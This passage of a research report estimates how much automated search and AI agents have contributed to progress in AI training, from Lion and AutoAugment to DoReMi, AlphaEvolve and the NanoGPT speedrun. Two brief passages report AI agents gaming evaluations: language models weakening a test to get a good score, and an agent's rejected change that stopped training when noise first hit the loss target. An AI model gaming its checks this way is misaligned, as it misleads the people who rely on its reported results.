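| 1.00x | No difference, as in Google's largest language models | 0% |
| 1.05x | A generous allowance for the cases where Lion did slightly better | 0.6% |
| 2.00x | Google's best small-scale result, on books | 7.9% |

The plausible range is from slightly below zero to about 0.6%. This assumes that Lion's gain is independent of the other parts and that results from models of up to 520 million parameters apply to much larger ones, although both independent benchmarks found that Lion did worse as models grew. The 7.9% is only an outer limit, because the 2x saving did not appear in Google's own larger models.

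Lion may account for a larger share of progress in image recognition, where Google's results were better. If the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2023, as Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate implies, a 2x gain would be about 7% of the total progress on a log scale. This assumes that the saving on one large image transformer applies to the whole field, and that developers of such models switched to Lion.

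## Automated tuning of settings, augmentation and data mixtures

Lion's reported advantage over AdamW depended heavily on how well each optimizer was tuned. Any comparison between an old method and a new one has the same weakness. Automated choices about training data are also a form of tuning, and some have reportedly produced large savings.

### How tuning works

In grid search, someone lists a few values for each setting, and a program trains a network with every combination. The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of settings. Five values for each of six settings require 5⁶ = 15,625 runs.

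Random search draws each setting's value at random from a range. It usually finds good values sooner than grid search, because a few settings tend to matter far more than the rest. Suppose the learning rate matters and a second setting hardly does. In 25 runs, a 5×5 grid tests only five learning rates, while random search tests 25.

Neither method learns from earlier runs. Bayesian search does, by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried combination x, the model predicts the loss and how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is to try the combination with the highest expected improvement:

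EI(x) = average of max(0, best loss so far − loss at x)

If the best loss so far is 3.00 and one candidate will almost certainly give 2.99, its expected improvement is 0.01. Another candidate has an equal chance of giving 2.80 or 3.30, so its expected improvement is half of 0.20, or 0.10. The program tries the second one, even though its average loss is worse, because a bad result wastes only one run.

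Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used a Bayesian tuner that needed about 1,500 runs for one network. They estimated that a grid search would need nearly 8,000 runs to get close to the same result. That figure seems to be 6⁵ (7,776), but a grid with five values for each of six settings has 5⁶ (15,625) combinations, so the tuner's advantage was probably about twice what they reported.

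### Why tuning is part of every measured gain

Every training run needs settings, and bad ones waste compute. If the old method uses u times as much compute as it would with its best settings, and the new method uses v times as much, then

measured gain = true gain × u/v

The effects of tuning cancel only when u and v are equal. Researchers rarely know either number, so they usually credit the whole measured gain to the new method.

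Hernandez and Brown's first learning-rate schedule cut the rate tenfold on the 31st pass through the data, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on exactly that pass. Smoothing the schedule often gained them 2x to 4x, which would be 18% to 37% of the 44-fold total on a log scale. That is more than the 15% for the last step, which came from automated search, yet the schedule isn't among the five causes they list. People made this change, so it doesn't count as automated progress.

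The record covers only final training runs, so it also leaves out the compute used for tuning. Hernandez and Brown note that some inventions let a network train well over a much wider range of settings, which should prevent many failed runs.

### Tuning can erase progress

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two newer designs for language modelling: the Recurrent Highway Network, designed by people, and a cell that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found by automated search in 2016, the best of thousands of candidates. Melis's team gave all three the same parameter budget and used the same tuner to set the learning rate, weight decay, several kinds of dropout and the split of parameters between the word embeddings and the rest of the network.

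The table shows perplexity on Penn Treebank (a small collection of news text) and Wikitext-2 (Wikipedia articles), and bits per character on Enwik8 (raw Wikipedia text). Lower scores are better on all three. The tuned networks have 24 million parameters in the first two tests and 46 million in the third.

| Network | Penn Treebank, earlier published result | Penn Treebank, tuned | Wikitext-2, tuned | Enwik8, tuned |
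|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |
| Searched cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |

In the published results on Penn Treebank, the searched cell's perplexity was 5.0 points better than the LSTM's, but after tuning it was 1.4 points worse. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters reached 59.6, better than the 62.4 that Zoph and Le had reported for a searched network with 54 million.

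The LSTM improved partly because of other changes, such as extra skip connections. The effect of tuning is easier to isolate on Wikitext-2, where a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2. That 10.4-point improvement is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and the searched cell.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the searched cell, which Melis's team gave only one layer in the two word-level tests. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5 on Penn Treebank, effectively tying with the searched cell, because the team considers only gaps of about 1.0 or more reliable. On Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM still led by 3.9 points. The search had used Penn Treebank to score its candidates, and Melis and colleagues suggest that the cell may have been fitted too closely to that text. If so, the search found a design suited to one small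 dataset and contributed almost nothing to general progress.

Tuning can also shrink the lead of a hand-designed method, such as the Adam optimizer. Researchers had reported that plain gradient descent could not train transformers at all. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers on a 160-million-parameter language model. With batches of 256 text sequences, Adam reached a perplexity of 28.2 and gradient descent with momentum reached 33.1. With batches of 64, the scores were 28.8 and 30.8, so the gap fell from 4.9 points to 2.0. With batches of 8 and 16, gradient descent did slightly better than Adam on models of 410 million and one billion parameters.

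Such small batches are impractical for large models, because developers split each batch among many chips. The billion-parameter run took 850,000 steps and five days on one chip. But a token takes the same number of operations in a small batch as in a large one, so the small-batch run uses no more FLOPs. Much of Adam's value may therefore be that it works with large batches, which saves time. Gundlach's 1.67x figure for AdamW over gradient descent with momentum could be quite different at another batch size.

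### AutoAugment and the rules that replaced it

Augmentation means distorting training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that a network trains on more varied data. For a long time, people chose the distortions by hand. In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) had a program choose them from 16 operations, most of which came from a standard image library.

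A policy in their search consisted of five pairs of operations. Each operation was one of 16 types, with one of 11 probabilities of being applied and one of 10 strengths, so there were (16 × 11 × 10)¹⁰, or about 3 × 10³², possible policies. A controller like NASNet's tried about 15,000 policies per dataset on small networks, and the team then combined the best five into one policy with 25 pairs. During training, each image got one of these pairs at random.

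To save compute, AutoAugment trained its small networks on 4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for ImageNet, but the searches still took about 5,000 and 15,000 GPU-hours, respectively. AutoAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 77.6%, and AmoebaNet-C's from 83.1% to 83.5%.

The team's own ablations suggest that the search helped. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet had an error of 3.9% with standard distortions, 3.1% with cutout added, and 2.6% with both cutout and AutoAugment. Fully random policies averaged 3.1%, no better than cutout alone. Keeping the chosen operations but randomising their probabilities and strengths gave 3.0%. By this test, the search accounted for 0.5 points of the 1.3-point reduction in error, and cutout, which people invented, accounted for the other 0.8.

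A much simpler method did about as well. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) picks operations at random and replaces AutoAugment's policy with two numbers: how many operations to apply to each image, and one strength for all of them. These have only about 100 possible settings, so a small grid search is enough. RandAugment's error on the same wide ResNet was 2.7%. Its accuracy matched AutoAugment's 77.6% with ResNet-50, and with EfficientNet-B7 it reached 85.0%, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for the baseline.

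Cubuk's team traced AutoAugment's weakness to the small networks used in its search. The best distortion strength rose steadily with the width of the network and the number of training images. A search on a small network and a few thousand images therefore picks distortions that are too weak for the final training run. Tuning RandAugment takes so little compute that it can be done on the full-size network and dataset.

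Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, then removed the tuning altogether. Their rule applies one random operation to each image at a random strength. They also re-ran the standard distortions as a baseline. In their comparison, search cost is a multiple of the cost of one training run:

| Method | Search cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distortions | 0 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
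| AutoAugment | 40x to 800x | 98.0% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 4x to 80x | 98.0% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 0 | 98.2% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

The new ImageNet baseline is 0.9 points above the 76.3% that AutoAugment took from an older paper. Against this baseline, AutoAugment's gain on ResNet-50 falls from 1.3 points to 0.4, close to the margin of error of about 0.3 points.

Under the counterfactual test, search gets little credit except for timing. AutoAugment appeared 16 months before RandAugment and almost three years before TrivialAugment, so it made strong augmentation available earlier. It may also have helped people find the simpler rules. For instance, a pattern found by another automated search partly inspired RandAugment's single strength setting. People supplied the list of operations for all three methods.

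### Choosing the proportions of training text

Developers train language models on a mixture of sources, such as web pages, books and code. The Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, uses proportions that its creators chose by judgement. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set them automatically in three steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
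2. Train a second model of the same size while adjusting the proportions. Whenever its loss on a source is above the reference model's, that source's weight is multiplied by e raised to the power of the difference. The weights are then rescaled to add up to one.
3. Average the weights over the whole run and use them to train the large model.

The method shifts training towards sources where the second model can still improve. The two models perform similarly on text that is very easy or too random for any model to predict, so that text gets less weight. On The Pile, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 11% to 0.4%.

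An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture took 75,000 steps to match the average accuracy of one trained on the default mixture for 200,000 steps, measured on five question-answering and text-completion tasks. Xie and colleagues report this as a 2.6x speedup. The two small models used 8% as much compute as the full 200,000-step run, and including that compute reduces the speedup to about 2.2x.

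The saving depends on how good the original proportions were. Google had already tuned the proportions of another dataset, GLaM, using the results of downstream tasks. DoReMi matched them without using those tasks, but it saved no training compute over the existing mixture. The chosen weights also aren't very stable. With a one-billion-parameter model in step 2, DoReMi favoured a different collection of web pages.

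In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models, each with one million parameters, on random mixtures of 17 sources from The Pile. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from its mixture. The regression can score a million mixtures in under ten seconds, and the team used the average of the best 100. Its ranking of new mixtures had a 97% correlation with the true ranking for models a thousand times larger. The whole procedure used about 2% of the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters, and about a tenth of what DoReMi used.

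Billion-parameter models averaged 45.1% on 14 tests when trained with The Pile's own proportions, 46.8% with DoReMi's and 47.3% with RegMix's. Liu and colleagues also tried training only on web text, which needs no search, and the average was 46.8%, the same as with DoReMi. That gain of 1.7 points over the default is 77% of RegMix's 2.2-point gain, which leaves 23% attributable to the search.

### Later tests of automatic mixing

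Other teams found smaller and less consistent benefits. *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) tested two published sets of DoReMi weights on a different model. Based on the reported differences, one set lowered perplexity by about 2.5% compared with The Pile's default mixture, and the other was no better than the default. The paper's own method, which adjusts the proportions throughout the main training run, lowered perplexity by 4.8% compared with the default.

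In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of data sources. No existing method for choosing the proportions consistently beat equal proportions, which need no extra training runs, and the worst result was 6.9 perplexity points behind equal proportions. They showed that DoReMi and similar methods all assume a simple formula linking proportions to loss. The formula fitted well, but the methods often estimated its parameters poorly. Their method, also called Aioli, estimates the parameters during training. It beat equal proportions on all six combinations, but by only 0.27 points on average.

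*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the highest average accuracy for its own new method, DoGraph, at 37.9%, compared with 36.5% for DoReMi, 35.7% for RegMix and 35.4% for equal proportions. DoReMi beat RegMix, the reverse of the result in the RegMix paper. In all four comparisons, from RegMix to DoGraph, the team's own method came first, much as new optimizers usually beat AdamW in the papers that introduce them.

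Newer methods mostly refine RegMix's approach. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) clusters text by content, tests mixtures of the clusters on small models, and repeats the process around the most promising mixtures. *MergeMix* (2026) lists other variants from 2025, including ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which uses Bayesian search to choose the proportions.

Tiny models may be poor guides to the abilities developers now care about most. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), researchers had validated automatic methods such as RegMix and CLIMB only on simple general abilities. Very small models learn too little mathematics or programming to show which mixture is better for either, so many developers run expensive experiments with mid-sized models instead. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), however, describes better results with small models. Its AutoMixer system trained many of them on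 variations of a human-designed mixture, and the optimised mixture brought large gains in coding and mathematics, with modest losses on several commonsense tests.

### How much of the gain from data was automated?

Automated search probably contributed very little to the 12.0x gain from newer data between 2019 and 2025. The newest dataset in that comparison came from a learned quality filter. Developers train a small classifier on examples of good and bad text, use it to score web pages, and keep the pages with high scores. This isn't an automated search, because people decide which filters to try and compare the models trained on the results. In an automated search, a program would generate many filters, train a model on each filter's output, and keep the best filter.

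As a rough ceiling, automatic mixing would account for 38% of the 12.0x gain on a log scale (log 2.6 / log 12.0) if that gain included a saving as large as DoReMi's 2.6x. If a simple preference for web text could have provided 77% of the benefit, as in the RegMix experiment, the search's own share falls to about 9%. This estimate assumes that points of accuracy are approximately proportional to the logarithm of compute. Where equal proportions did just as well, the search's share is zero.

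The automated share could be much larger in future. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like progress automated researchers could make by training models on different data and comparing their performance. People have done most of this work so far, but each test has a clear score, which makes the work easier to automate than many other parts of research. The trouble with small models and mathematics suggests some of these tests would still need a lot of compute.

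### Do scaling-law fits count as search?

A scaling-law fit works much like RegMix. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the losses, and solve it for the best balance of parameters and data. The Chinchilla correction came from experiments of this kind. It accounts for 16% of Gundlach's total on a log scale, so its classification matters more than that of any searched component in language models.

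The correction to Kaplan's balance between model size and training data depended on people designing better experiments, which is a good reason to count it as hand-designed. Kaplan's team had also fitted curves to many training runs, and got the balance wrong. The correction could be counted as automated because a program picked the final numbers from a huge range of possibilities, using the results of many runs. Even then it would be tuning, because the program sets two quantities and can't change the model's design.

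| Tally | Fits count as hand-designed | Fits count as automated tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, before correcting for overlap | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Chinchilla correction | 0% | 16% |
| Automated share of the 3,360x total | 1.9% | 18% |
| Automated share of Barnett's 36 innovations | 1 (3%) | 3 (8%) |

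## Language-model-guided search: AlphaEvolve and the NanoGPT speedrun

Unlike a scaling-law fit, language-model-guided search can change almost any part of the training program, including settings, layers and the code that runs the layers on a chip. Its measured effect on training has been small so far. Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with a 1% cut in the training time of its Gemini models, and AI agents account for roughly 1% of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun, the best-documented public competition. In a controlled experiment in August 2026, an agent came much closer to matching people, but it relied on ideas similar to published ones.

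### How the loop works

The searches behind Primer and Lion edited programs at random, while a language model's edits look more like those a programmer would try. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, describe a typical system. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the parent, some of the best programs so far, a few weaker ones chosen at random, and measurements of how each performed.
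3. The language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. A test program runs the edited version briefly to catch errors, then trains a network with it and stores the result in the database.

Their score is the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss, so lower is better. The database keeps several populations of programs separate and occasionally moves the best ones between them, which stops one early success from crowding out everything else. The test program keeps the training data fixed and supplies its own loss function, because a language model can otherwise get a good score by weakening the test.

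Jin and colleagues tried the system on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model. They started from a script that took 175.2 seconds. OpenAI's o3 model wrote about 900 programs, and the fastest took 172.68 seconds, or 1.4% less. Its main change was to store the large weight matrices as 16-bit numbers. o3 wrote the best programs when asked to describe an idea in words before writing code, but it also wrote many more broken ones that way.

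### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses the same kind of loop with two Gemini models, a fast one that proposes many ideas and a stronger one that proposes better ones. In its best-known result for AI training, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces. This made the kernel, the small program that performs the multiplication on a chip, run 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

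These two figures give a rough idea of how much of the training time the kernel used. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the change cut the kernel's running time by 19%. For that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, which is also the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

A 1% cut in time is a gain of 1/0.99, or 1.01x. Epoch AI's central estimate of progress in language models is 3x per year, so the log share of one year's progress is

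log 1.01 / log 3 ≈ 0.9%

At that size, it would take about 110 such discoveries in a year to produce the whole 3x.

Even the 0.9% mixes two kinds of measurement. The 3x is a fall in training FLOPs. A faster kernel doesn't reduce FLOPs, so a FLOP-based estimate would exclude AlphaEvolve's kernel, just as it excludes FlashAttention. A time-based estimate would include the kernel, but also everything human engineers did that year to speed up training. The total would probably be larger than 3x and AlphaEvolve's share smaller than 0.9%.

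Google DeepMind reports other savings that don't belong in either total. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Kernel optimization that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. This could speed up research even when each improvement is small.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described regular use of the system in designing Google's TPU chips. The system also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, taking two days where people had previously needed months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The largest training gain it reports for a transformer is from a customer, the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

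At a rate of 3x per year, a doubling would be 63% of a year's progress on a log scale. But Klarna's starting point was probably much less optimized than Gemini's. If so, part of the gain came from adopting known engineering. The untuned AdamW baselines discussed earlier inflated the gains of new optimizers in the same way.

### The speedrun's 77 records

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct calculation because every record has a published time and a description. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) sets the task of training a language model on eight H100 graphics processors until its loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28, as fast as possible. The baseline, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes in May 2024. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer and the code, but not the stream of training text. If they change more than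 the engineering, they must submit enough runs to show that reaching the target wasn't luck.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the first 77 speedrun records in April 2026. The records came from 36 contributors, who had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to help grade each record by depth and by origin.

METR graded the depth of each record as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough. A shallow record makes a change such as installing a newer version of a software library or changing one setting. A moderate record adapts a method in a way that takes expertise, such as raising the batch size in three phases. A deep record has a new or non-obvious idea, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely, such as Muon. Shallow and moderate records produced about 21x of the 31x speedup, or 89% on a log scale. One of the largest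 cut the time by 30% just by adopting a newly released library for computing attention.

For origin, METR separated ideas taken directly from a paper or library from those that contestants adapted heavily or invented during the race:

| Origin of the idea | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6x | 14% |

The log shares, calculated from METR's gains, add up to 101% because of rounding. Most of the 31x came from bringing an old baseline up to date, which is easier than extending the frontier. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

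### The agents' share of the record

The official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to an AI agent and a human contributor. The teams behind these four records had built systems specifically for machine-learning research instead of using an ordinary coding assistant. The table lists each record's log share, calculated from its cut in training time.

| Record | Agent | Main change | Cut in time | Log share of the 31x |
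|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between chips, gates on skip connections, lower-precision numbers | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one kernel | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 69 | Aster | Faster memory access in kernels | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter texts early in training | Between 0% and 10% | Between 0% and 3.1% |

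Hiverge's figure comes from the official times of 2.656 and 2.625 minutes. *Aster* (2026) reports the figure for Locus and Aster's own times of 96.8 and 95.2 seconds. Station's figure has only an upper limit, because its record was one of nine that together cut the time from 95.2 seconds at record 69 to 85.56 seconds at record 78. If Station's improvement was average for those nine, its share is about 0.3%.

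The first three add up to 1.1%. The agents' share is about 1.4% if Station's record was average-sized, and at most 4.2%. The three measured records together saved less time than a single human record from January 2026. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, reports that the human record saved 5.6 seconds, mostly by adding a table of learned numbers for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

Dividing the agents' gains by all progress since May 2024 is a little unfair, because the first agent record dates from September 2025. From just before that record to the 77th, the time fell from 2.656 to 1.43 minutes, a gain of 1.86x. The agents' share of this later gain is about 8%, again assuming that Station's record brought an average gain. They set 4 of those 46 records, or 9%, so on average an agent's record cut the time by about as much as a person's. METR graded all four as shallow to moderate and found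 that they looked much like a random sample of recent human records.

Station also found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. A program that checks everything thoroughly may be useful in ways that a count of new ideas doesn't measure.

Older automated search may have contributed more to the speedrun than these agents did. The fifth record added four changes, including squared ReLU, which Primer's search found in 2021. Together they cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, which is 11% of the total speedup on a log scale. Nobody published their separate gains, but an equal split would give squared ReLU about 3%, twice the agents' 1.4%.

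Counting FLOPs instead of time would shrink the agents' share further. By October 2025, training tokens had fallen 13.7x, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, and training time had fallen 19x, so tokens processed per second had risen only 1.4x. If the operations per token stayed about the same, most of the speedrun's progress would also show up as a fall in FLOPs. But Locus and Aster changed only how the chips carried out the calculations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes about 1 second to a new gate on skip connections, which matches part of Hiverge's record. That second, about 0.2% of the total, is probably the only part of the agents' gains that a FLOP count would capture, apart from Station's record.

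In July 2026, METR reported that the list had grown to 82 records by April, with a total gain of 33x. Even if agents had set all five records added since METR's first count, their share would rise by only a little over one percentage point.

### Repeating known progress

A record list shows only successes, so several teams have run agents under controlled conditions. The earliest of these tests, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), turned the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent received the previous record's code and tried to match the next record, which people had already set. Sometimes it also received hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The agents struggled even with detailed hints.

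Later agents have done better, though results vary widely. The AI company Prime Intellect ran the largest public test, using a separate track of the speedrun where contestants can change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and related settings. The goal is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, regardless of how long each step takes.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 runs by 18 models, lasting up to about eight days. Each agent had eight H200 processors, no internet access and a baseline that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human entry. To claim an improvement, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds and beat a slightly stricter loss target than the official one.

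Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came closest, with 2,726 steps. It closed 81.7% of the gap, or 80% on a log scale (log(3,290/2,726) / log(3,290/2,600)). It had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so more than half of its improvement came later. Claude Opus 5 was next, closing 54% of the gap, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

The models mostly found the same good ideas but differed in how carefully they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as a failure of the idea. The best models repeated tests with borderline results, retried failed ideas after changing the recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. The same kind of dependence between parts makes ablations difficult to interpret.

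None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The result is also not a compute-equivalent gain, because an optimizer that needs fewer steps but does more work in each one may save no compute. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so 81.7% is a best result rather than a typical one. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps.

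The figure is much lower on NanoGPT-Bench, a test from Intology, the company behind Locus. Prime Intellect reports that agents given about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without internet access, recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two results are hard to compare because the models, time limits and rules differed. The starting point probably matters too, since it is easier to make progress from a plain baseline that still lacks well-known improvements than from code that people have spent a year refining.

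Experiments with autoresearch, Karpathy's agent, support the same conclusion. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares it with a team of agents that divide the work into architecture, optimizer and schedule. On nanochat, Karpathy's small training program for language models, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that took the single agent 65. When both started from a tuned version, the single agent made no improvement in 100 experiments. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. The team's first improvement came from changing the order of a normalization step, which the single agent had never tried.

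*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests a wider range of code. An agent gets one of ten research projects and four hours on a GPU to improve the project's training algorithm. Agents succeed only sometimes, and the result depends heavily on how much reasoning the agent is allowed to do before acting.

### Going beyond the human record

Agents can also start from the latest record and try to beat it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks of such attempts on the optimizer track. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 hours. Claude's best recipe needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human entry.

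At this scale, someone would have to use the new recipe 500,000 times, saving 2% each time, to recover the compute used by the search's 10,000 runs. This assumes that each step takes the same time as before and that a run uses as much compute as the average run in the search. The search is worthwhile only if the recipe also works for much larger models.

The agents failed to improve on the baseline when they could try only ideas that passed a novelty check. They did best when they could read and combine methods that other contestants had just published, but they tended to add components without checking whether the old ones still helped. A late round of removals improved the record by about 20 steps. By August the human record was 2,600 steps, well ahead of the agents' May result.

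METR's July study compares agents with human researchers by cost. It measures the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and used a language model to estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in the record time, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

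METR tested six models as agents, giving each up to five days and $10,000, with 32 H100s, to improve on record 78. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. The two best models made real improvements, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. At the human rate of improvement per dollar, $10,000 would have produced about 4%.

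The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300 and depended heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison puts the agents at some disadvantage. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would need far fewer. However, METR expects cheaper experiments would do little to raise the largest improvement an agent reached. The human figure leaves out the work of researchers whose papers inspired the contestants. It also excludes computing costs, though the two contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

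According to METR, running an agent twice doesn't double the benefit, even if the agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks them quickly, and a second agent of the same kind finds them bare. A person works more slowly but can reach higher. If this is right, the agents' share of progress will depend less on how much money people spend on them than on which kinds of improvement they can find.

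The speedrun's maintainer reviewed Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept. The accepted ideas accounted for roughly half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code best and described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The rejected changes included stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target, which exploits noise in the test.

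At least one company reports a stronger result. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* describes a system from Recursive Superintelligence, a new company co-founded by Tian Yuandong, that set new records on the speedrun, the nanochat task and a third benchmark. But the log share depends on how much the system improved on earlier entries, and improvements to code this heavily optimized are usually small.

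### Disputes over what the results mean

The models may have learned the winning ideas during training. METR found such contamination when it started agents from record 12, whose successors had long been public. An agent that starts from the newest record has no later record to copy, but it may still know a useful method from a paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun itself.

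Contamination matters less for measuring the agents' share of progress than for the counterfactual test. An old idea saves as much compute as a new one, and imported and adapted ideas account for about 87% of the speedrun's total progress on a log scale. If the agents' share excluded borrowed ideas, the human share would have to exclude them too. Borrowing is a serious objection under the counterfactual test, however. Someone else would probably have tried a published method before long, so the agent brought the gain forward by weeks or months at most.

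Human steering is harder to correct for. People share credit with agents for all four official agent records, and nobody outside the teams knows how much those people directed the work. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, staff intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were progress checks, but one clarified that the agents should keep improving on each new record, which was already in their instructions. Another time, staff restarted Claude after it had stopped working, and it then looked at the latest human entries and found a method that became central to its best recipe. Staff gave much less help in the August runs. Each agent got a rulebook and one short message, which the system repeated if the agent got stuck.

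Unreported failures could make the agents look better than they are. None of the four teams disclosed how much compute its agent had used or how many attempts had failed. People's failures are also missing from the record, and the contestants METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. At the same time, the official list probably understates how much AI helped, because a person who used an ordinary coding assistant may appear as the only contributor.

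It remains unclear whether gains in a 124-million-parameter model carry over to the models that companies sell. *Modded-NanoGPT* includes one useful test. Its organisers scaled up the code of October 18, 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for the original recipe, a gain of 2.5x. The record on the small model that day was 12.0 to 13.1 minutes, a gain of 3.4x to 3.8x, so about 70% of the gain carried over on a log scale. However, the two gains are based on different measures of success, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model is still small.

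Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains in language models came from changes whose value grows with compute. An agent that scores ideas on two-minute training runs may have trouble recognizing such changes. Human contestants have the same problem, but Muon, a method from the speedrun, has been used to train very large models. No method from an agent's record has publicly been used that way yet.

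### What the laboratories report

AI companies run much larger experiments than the speedrun, but most of their public figures don't measure algorithmic progress. METR's July study summarises several figures from Anthropic. Staff who used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Four of 18 people surveyed thought it could replace a junior researcher after three more months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic also reports an eightfold increase in the code its staff add to its products and systems. In METR's own survey, the estimated productivity gain was about 2x, and both organisations urge caution about such estimates.

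None of these figures translates directly into a compute-equivalent gain, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms, and a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. METR notes that experiments are a substantial part of the cost of research at leading companies.

According to Machine Heart, Anthropic has also reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code and can speed up training code by about 52x. That is more than the NanoGPT speedrun's total speedup over two years, so the starting program probably had a lot of room for improvement. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's internal research test as a small task in which an agent optimizes a model on CPUs instead of GPUs. If the 52x comes from a test like that, it is evidence of what Claude can do with unoptimized code, and it can't be compared with the 1% to 1.5%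 that agents gained on code people had already refined.

Only one of these company figures, Google DeepMind's 1%, measures a change in the training of a production model. That figure covers one kernel, and the company has not published a total for all of AlphaEvolve's changes to Gemini's training.
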